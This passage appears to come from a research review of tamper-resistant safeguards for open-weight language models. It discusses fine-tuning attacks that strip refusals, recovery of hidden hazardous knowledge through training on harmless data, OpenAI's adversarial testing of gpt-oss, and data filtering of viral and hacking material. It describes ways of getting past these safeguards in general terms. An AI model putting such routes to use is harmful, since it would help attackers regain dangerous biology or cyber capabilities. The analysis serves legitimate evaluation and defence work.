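The weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data is harmful, is more like an accident than a deliberate attack. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records might well include a few harmful examples by mistake, but an attacker has no reason to dilute the harmful data. The result suggests that developers can tune a defence to prevent some accidents, but that this gives almost no protection against attackers.

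### What automated search misses

An automated search is good at ruling out poor settings as the reason an attack failed. It is also repeatable and doesn't depend on how much the tester wants to break the defence. But it can only find attacks that its designers included. For example, SpecDef inserts extra layers into a model, and no choice of learning rate or batch size will remove them. A person who has read about the method can see at once that merging those layers with their neighbours would undo it.

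Carlini and colleagues warn that running many nearly identical attacks adds little, so more trials of the same kind don't make up for missing strategies. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet understands in general which attack settings a test needs and which are redundant.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have defeated all of the thirteen defences they studied. Automation may now be possible, because coding agents can read a paper about a defence, guess where it is weak and write the attack. This will help both testers and attackers.

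TamperBench also tests only whether models refuse harmful requests, so its results don't show whether missing knowledge is hard to restore. Most of its tests use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that easier methods that involve no training can also defeat safeguards built to resist fine-tuning, so a count of training steps may miss the easiest attack.

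### Recovery from unrelated data

Most tests of tamper resistance assume that an attacker will train on the harmful material the defence is meant to block. Qi and colleagues instead fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They tested two different sets of pairs, running each five times. Earlier researchers had compiled each set to use as an attack, so 100 ordinary examples might not have the same effect.

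TAR's developers included text to preserve the model's harmless abilities. When researchers trained the model on this text, it regained most of its WMDP-Bio score, whether they used TAR's attack code or their own.

Qi and colleagues take such a recovery as a sign that the defence had only hidden the information, so they advise researchers to be careful with the words "unlearning" and "forgetting". They also report that Łucki and colleagues found something similar in other unlearning methods.

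The inference depends on the new data being unrelated. This may be a weakness in the TAR result, because the harmless text for TAR's first version had turned out to contain a good deal of biology. The RepNoise result has a different weakness, because answering harmful questions is partly a general skill, and a model could relearn from harmless examples how to give fluent, direct answers. Still, 100 examples are far too few to teach the content of those answers, so that content must have survived the defence.

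An attack is also cheaper if training on unrelated data can restore a model's hazardous knowledge. Text on hazardous biology may be the most expensive thing an attacker needs, perhaps costing hundreds of times as much as the computation. If a safeguard only hides the knowledge, the attacker can do without that text. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did not recover when trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, so the scarcity of hazardous text still offers some protection there. A test that leaves out unrelated data can't show whether an attacker needs the hazardous text.

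### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can assume that attackers will succeed in removing a safeguard instead of predicting how they will do it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

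Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

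Further training brought refusals close to 0% without reducing the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and work through expert-made problems. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. The cybersecurity training made little difference. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss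 nor o3 completed any task without hints.

OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached "High" in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

A failed attack by OpenAI is better evidence than a failed attack by a university group with a few graphics cards, since few attackers have comparable tools. But Wallace and colleagues say OpenAI's training sets were small and its software tools simple. They also didn't retrain the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. Leaving them out may not have mattered much. The filtering had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same filtering.

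The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do without gpt-oss. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it increases risk, because a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level.

OpenAI wanted to release the model it was testing, but it did publish the test. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

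A model can pass this kind of test only if it isn't very dangerous without its safeguards. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached "High", OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private or show that the safeguards would hold. Wallace and colleagues say that even small open-weight models could reach that level if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace, and that developers may then need approaches such as tamper-resistant training.

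### Thousands of modified models

Some real attackers publish their results without saying how much effort they needed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags meaning that someone had removed their safeguards. Some of these models are advertised for cyberattacks. Hugging Face took down one of them in October, but others stayed up.

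The count shows that removing safeguards is common and that many people share the results. It doesn't show how well tamper-resistant training works, because the tags don't record what kind of safeguard each original model had or how much effort it took to remove. The tags are also only the uploader's description, and one uploader says their modified model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Several entries can be versions of the same model, and nobody can count failed attempts or unpublished successes.

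The count also doesn't measure harm. Stokel-Walker quotes the developer of a tool for removing safeguards, who says that using it doesn't make a model's purpose malicious. People may just want a model that refuses less often. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know who downloads these models and what they do with them, but a hosting site can't track what happens on a user's own machine.

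### Whom limited protection stops

Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard that fails against an expert may still prevent accidents or increase the effort the average attacker needs. They ask developers to say which of these benefits they are claiming. Their defence of limited protection is reasonable, and the tuned version of Booster shows that such protection is possible.

Against deliberate misuse, its value depends heavily on whether successful attackers share their results. Suppose that 500 people try to break a safeguard, that each has a 1% chance of success, and that anyone who succeeds uploads the modified model. The safeguard stops about 495 of them, but the chance that at least one succeeds is

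$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

Once one attacker shares a model with the safeguard removed, the other 499 only need to download it, and so do people who never attempted an attack. If successful attackers kept their models private, the same safeguard would permanently stop 99% of attempts.

People already routinely share models whose refusal training has been removed. Someone who has restored a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens might be less willing to publish it, and a hosting site might be quicker to remove it. Stokel-Walker quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but distinguishes this from unrestricted mass distribution. Hosting sites can help limit such distribution by removing modified models.

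## What protection costs in capability

A safeguard that stops only some attackers may still be worth having if the model stays nearly as useful to honest users. To decide whether it is, a developer has to compare the effort the safeguard adds for attackers with the capability the model loses. Both are hard to measure, and the usual mistakes make a safeguard look better than it is.

Real effort can never be higher than measured effort, so a test can overstate protection. A similar argument shows that a test can understate damage. Let $d_j$ be the model's loss in ability $j$, let $J$ be all the abilities that users care about, and let $K$ be the ones the developer tested. Then

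$$\max_{j \in K} d_j \;\le\; \max_{j \in J} d_j$$

If each test measures its ability correctly, the worst capability loss a developer finds is a lower bound on the worst loss there is. Testing more abilities can only raise that figure, just as trying more attacks can only lower the measured protection. But a test can overstate a loss, for instance if the model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong format.

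### Where the damage comes from

Damage at release is already in the weights that everyone downloads, so honest users bear it whether or not anyone attacks the model.

An attacker's fine-tuning can ruin any model, even one with no defence, if the learning rate is too high or the model is trained too much on narrow data. This damage affects only the attacker, who may be able to avoid it by choosing better settings.

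Self-destructing defences such as CTRAP are designed to protect against attacks by damaging the model when one occurs. An honest user whose data happen to resemble an attacker's can also trigger this damage.

To tell whether a defence caused a model to lose ability during an attack, a tester has to run the same attack on the undefended model. If the undefended model loses as much ability, the loss came from a clumsy attack rather than from the defence.

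### TAR on a wider set of tests

The TAR paper measured capability loss at release mainly with MMLU, where the model lost about twelve points. Qi and colleagues tested both released TAR models more widely, running each test five times.

| Test | Undefended model | First TAR model | Replacement TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
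| MATH (competition maths) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |

The replacement model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing on MMLU and 94% of its score on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues found that the models often wrote nonsense. This does more harm on GSM8K because an MMLU question needs only one letter, while a maths problem needs several lines of working, and an error in any line can make the answer wrong. The two TAR models also had nearly the same MMLU score, although their BBH scores differed by more than 21 points.

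The researchers then wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used GPT-2, an older language model, to rate how fluent each model's answers were. GPT-2's perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, was 3.8 on the undefended model's answers, 5.0 on the first TAR model's and 16.4 on the replacement's. The replacement probably did worse because the cleaned text for the retain loss no longer contained much biology, which left little in the training to protect harmless biology.

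TAR also weakened the model's refusals on other topics. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the undefended model complied with 22.2%, the first TAR model with 58.3% and the replacement with 32.2%. On a second collection, HEx-PHI, the rates were 4.3%, 29.9% and 18.8%. A developer who tested only biology would have missed these increases.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Hossain and colleagues tested a released TAR model on MMLU-Pro. It scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%.

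Part of this drop comes from answer format. The scoring program looked for a letter, and the TAR model gave none in 22% of its responses, often writing out one of the options instead. The undefended model always gave a letter. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the full responses, the TAR model's score rose from 18% to 24%. Their main text attributes 8 points of the drop to format, but the regrading recovered only 6. A rough check supports the lower figure. If the answers without a letter had been as accurate as the rest, the score would have been 18/0.78, or about 23%. So about 6 of the 27 points came from format and about 21 from wrong answers.

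Even when the damage is real, the defence's method may not be the cause. When Hossain and colleagues applied the defence CTRL to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its MMLU-Pro score fell to about 8%, and the model repeated answers from the examples in the prompt. When they fine-tuned the original model on the same mix of data without CTRL's selection of examples, it behaved the same way. The data or the training settings therefore probably caused the damage, and different ones might have avoided it.

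T-Vaccine caused a similar collapse, but its developers had measured usefulness only after further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. They may never have intended the model to work well without that fine-tuning. That design would suit a company that always fine-tunes its models before use, but not people who run a model as downloaded.

### Why a broken model can look safe

Damaging a model lowers its harmfulness score just as a working safeguard does, because writing a harmful answer requires the ability to write a coherent one. VAA on Zephyr, the exception in the 72-run experiment by Zloczower and colleagues, may be an example. Its harmfulness stayed low throughout, but its capability score was 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 after the attack with the highest learning rate.

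The capability figure is an average over 600 questions from four multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 0.25. Relative to that baseline, VAA had removed more than half of Zephyr's ability before any attack began. The model still scored well above guessing, so it may have been refusing as well as failing, but the two scores alone can't distinguish refusal from failure.

Weak models can look resistant to tampering because they are less capable of giving useful harmful answers. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base. But the two refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

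The same breakdown is more favourable to TAR. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Some of its lower harmfulness therefore came from refusals, which the defence should produce. Reporting only the combined score hides this difference.

### Why a failed attack can look successful

Loss of ability can also make a test too harsh on a safeguard. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful result without limiting how much ability the model could lose, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. This model had no added defence, so the attack caused the whole drop.

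A model can get a high StrongREJECT score and still do very badly on an exam because the grader checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, but not whether it is correct. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can train a model to sound confident and detailed while destroying much of its knowledge. If testers count that as a successful attack, they may report less effort than a useful attack would need.

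A run by Zloczower and colleagues shows why harmfulness and capability need to be reported together. At the highest learning rate, VAA on Qwen3 became more harmful, but its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing. An attacker would have little use for the resulting model.

CTRAP on Zephyr is harder to judge, because whether the attack succeeded depends on how much capability loss the tester allows. The model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, far short of the collapse that CTRAP is meant to cause.

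An attack can even make a model more capable. Under the same learning rate, the capability score of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.451 to 0.537 as the model became more harmful. If the Vaccine safeguard had caused the lower starting score, honest users who ran the model as released would have had a less capable model, while the attacker regained the lost capability.

These capability figures come from four multiple-choice tests, so they could miss the garbled writing that the maths tests exposed in TAR. Zloczower and colleagues also used the same 600-question measure to choose settings for some of the defences, which probably made those defences look slightly less damaging than they would on new questions.

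### How much ability an attacked model may lose

Hossain and colleagues limit the loss in MMLU-Pro score to 10%. They say that this limit may not be a general requirement, but that it keeps the search from finding models that merely score well on the harmfulness test. The Qwen3-8B result shows that some limit is necessary, but the 10% figure is a matter of judgement and has three weaknesses.

The minimum score for a successful attack is set relative to the model's own score before the attack, so it ignores any capability the model lost to the protection before release. The undefended model starts at about 45% and has to finish at 40.5% or above, while TAR starts at 18% and has to finish at only 16.2% or above. An attack on TAR can therefore count as a success even when the resulting model would count as ruined if the attack had started from the undefended model.

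Measuring every model against the undefended one would create the opposite problem. TAR would be below 40.5% before any attack, so an attack would have to improve the model to succeed, and a developer could pass by releasing a model that had already lost much of its capability. A fixed capability threshold $c$, which the released model must also meet, avoids both problems. With $c$ at 40%, TAR would fail before any attack.

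The limit is also small compared with the noise in the test. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{560}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 points for a model that scores 45%. That model may lose 4.5 points, about twice the standard error. TAR may lose only 1.8 points, or ten questions, and its standard error is 1.6. The error in the difference between two tests on the same questions may be smaller, but chance could still decide some verdicts. With 40 trials per attack, a search could easily include a few models that passed by luck.

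The third weakness is that MMLU-Pro stands in for every other ability. In support of this choice, Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, maths and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. A large drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning sign. But the limit works only if a model with a small drop in MMLU-Pro is still good at everything else, and the comparison doesn't establish that. TAR, for example, lost only 16% of its score on the original MMLU but almost all of its ability to solve school maths problems.

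### What changes at 20%

A looser limit on capability loss allows more attacks, so the highest harmfulness among them cannot fall. Hossain and colleagues found that harmfulness rose further when they allowed a 20% loss instead of 10%, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. A developer who reported only the 10% results would make those two models look more resistant than they are to an attacker who can accept a somewhat weaker model.

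The choice can also change whether an attack counts as successful. In the CTRAP run on Zephyr, the model lost 12.7% of its capability score, so the attack would fail under a 10% limit and succeed under a 20% limit. If the tester first subtracted the 25% that guessing would score, the loss would be about 23%, and the attack would fail under both limits.

How much capability loss an attacker can accept depends on the task. Someone who wants harmful essays can accept a large drop in the model's exam score, but even a small drop may be too much for someone who wants help with a long technical task, because errors accumulate. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time completes the whole task 67% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%.

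How much capability loss an attacker will accept also depends on what other models are available. A strong model that has lost 20% of its score may still be better than any unprotected one, while a weak model may not be worth attacking even if it has lost only 5%. The most useful report therefore gives the attacked model's actual scores and the highest harmfulness reached under several limits on capability loss. Hossain and colleagues report harmfulness with a 10% limit, a 20% limit and no limit.

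### The side effects of filtering

Data filtering seems to cause much less damage outside its target than TAR does. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data and tested how well the models predicted hidden letters in 3,000 other proteins. Filtering changed the prediction loss by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, which alters the typical probability of the correct letter by about 0.8%. On these proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models were statistically equivalent within a margin of 0.02 nats.

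Maiwald and colleagues compared how much filtered and unfiltered models improved at predicting the effects of mutations as model size grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins.

Fine-tuning to undo the filtering harmed performance on non-viral proteins more than the filtering itself had. At 650 million parameters, the loss on those proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time fine-tuning had restored the viral abilities. That rise is small compared with the gap in loss on viral proteins that the attack closed, which was 0.36 to 0.44 nats. An attacker would end up with a model about as good as one without filtering.

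O'Brien and colleagues likewise found no loss of unrelated ability in their filtered language models. Their tests covered everyday physical reasoning, passage completion (two tests), and 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects, leaving out the four closest to biology. They tested school and college biology separately because they wanted the models to keep that knowledge. None of these tests needs a long written answer, so they could miss the kind of damage that TAR caused. But the filtered models had an ordinary training run on slightly different text, and there is no obvious reason for that to make a model write nonsense. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because earlier work had found that it harmed fluency and unrelated abilities. They also considered it delicate and expensive to run.

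Most of the capability loss from filtering is therefore in the filtered subject, where honest users also work. A filtered model is less useful to a vaccine researcher who wants to predict mutations in viral proteins. The researcher could restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, for under $80 at the prices in the protein study. This low price makes the filter a weak safeguard, but it also reduces the burden on legitimate specialists.

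These small numbers rest on narrow evidence. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design, and viral proteins are a fairly distinct category. A filter may do more damage, or remove less of the dangerous ability, when dangerous and useful material overlap heavily.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking and ordinary programming overlap. In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said that it had cut material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

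The test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) was demanding. It used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task to make the software run code the model chose, with the usual protections switched on.

The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training still raised the score by 47.7 points with the filter, compared with 57.2 points without it, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier calls the resulting score of 81% high for a model that anyone will be able to download.

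The effect may be small partly because Moonshot filtered late in training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with K3's existing knowledge. Maier says Moonshot removed security material from two later stages, the general mid-training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept the general coding tasks. A model that becomes much better at reading and debugging code will probably also become better at finding flaws in it.

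It is unclear how much the filter reduced K3.1 Pro's useful abilities, if at all. The model is still good at coding. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic. But neither Constantin nor Maier gives a coding score for the version without the filter, so we can't tell whether that version would have done better.

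As of early December 2026, no published test appears to measure how much fine-tuning would restore the lost hacking ability. The closest outside evidence is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which tested the model as released. On three new cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for testing attacks), K3.1 Pro did about as well as an Anthropic model from June 2026. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

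A recovery test would be useful, but most attackers would gain little from restoring what the filter removed. The filter lowered the score on Moonshot's test by 9.5 points, and Constantin reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. If the harmfulness threshold $h$ for this test were 50%, K3.1 Pro would fail before any attack. Moonshot's stated aim was more modest than tamper resistance, namely to avoid extending what freely available models can do.

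### How two defences can swap rank

Developers often choose between defences by comparing how long each one lasts under the same attack, but a shared attack setting can suit one defence much better than another. In the following example, with invented numbers, a developer tests defences P and Q on the same model. An outsider later tunes the attack separately for each defence and adds a maths test. Every attack in the table leaves the model capable enough for the attack to count as a success.

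| Invented result | No defence | Defence P | Defence Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam at release | 60% | 56% | 57% |
| Steps to recovery, shared attack | 50 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Steps to recovery, tuned attack | 40 | 80 | 300 |
| Maths problems at release | 70% | 12% | 66% |

Almost anyone would choose P over Q based on the developer's results. P multiplies the attacker's effort by 100 and lowers the model's exam score by four points, while Q multiplies the effort by eight and lowers the score by three points.

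The tuned attacks reverse the ranking of P and Q. P worked mainly by making the first steps of training unstable, and the shared attack had no warm-up to counter this. With a suitable warm-up, P only doubles the attacker's effort. Q depends less on the attack settings, so tuning helps the attacker much less, and Q still multiplies the effort by 7.5. The maths test shows that P also ruined the model's maths ability, which the exam didn't measure. P is therefore worse than Q on both protection and capability, although the developer's published numbers were all correct.

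Let $k = M/R$ be the factor by which measured effort overstates real effort. If P has the higher measured effort, it also has the higher real effort only when

$$\frac{k_P}{k_Q} < \frac{M_P}{M_Q}$$

In the example, P's measured effort was 12.5 times Q's. If no attack takes less effort than the tuned ones, $k_P$ is 62.5 and $k_Q$ is about 1.33, so $k_P/k_Q$ is about 47. That exceeds 12.5, so the ranking fails. Using the same attack on both defences doesn't make the two overstatements equal. Testers never know $k$, so even the tuned ranking could change again if someone found an attack on Q that took less effort.

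The rankings of GradDiff and TAR swapped less sharply in the SpecDef experiments. GradDiff lasted longer on average at a learning rate of 0.000005, though one unrecovered run probably inflated its average. TAR lasted longer when each defence faced the most effective learning rate tested against it.

Tuning the defence can also change the comparison. When Hossain and colleagues searched for better defence settings, the damage to capability at release shrank in five of six cases. Booster, for example, lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before the search and by 8 after it. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning each defence with a similar search, then searching again for the best attack on each finished model, with the same wide set of ability tests before and after.
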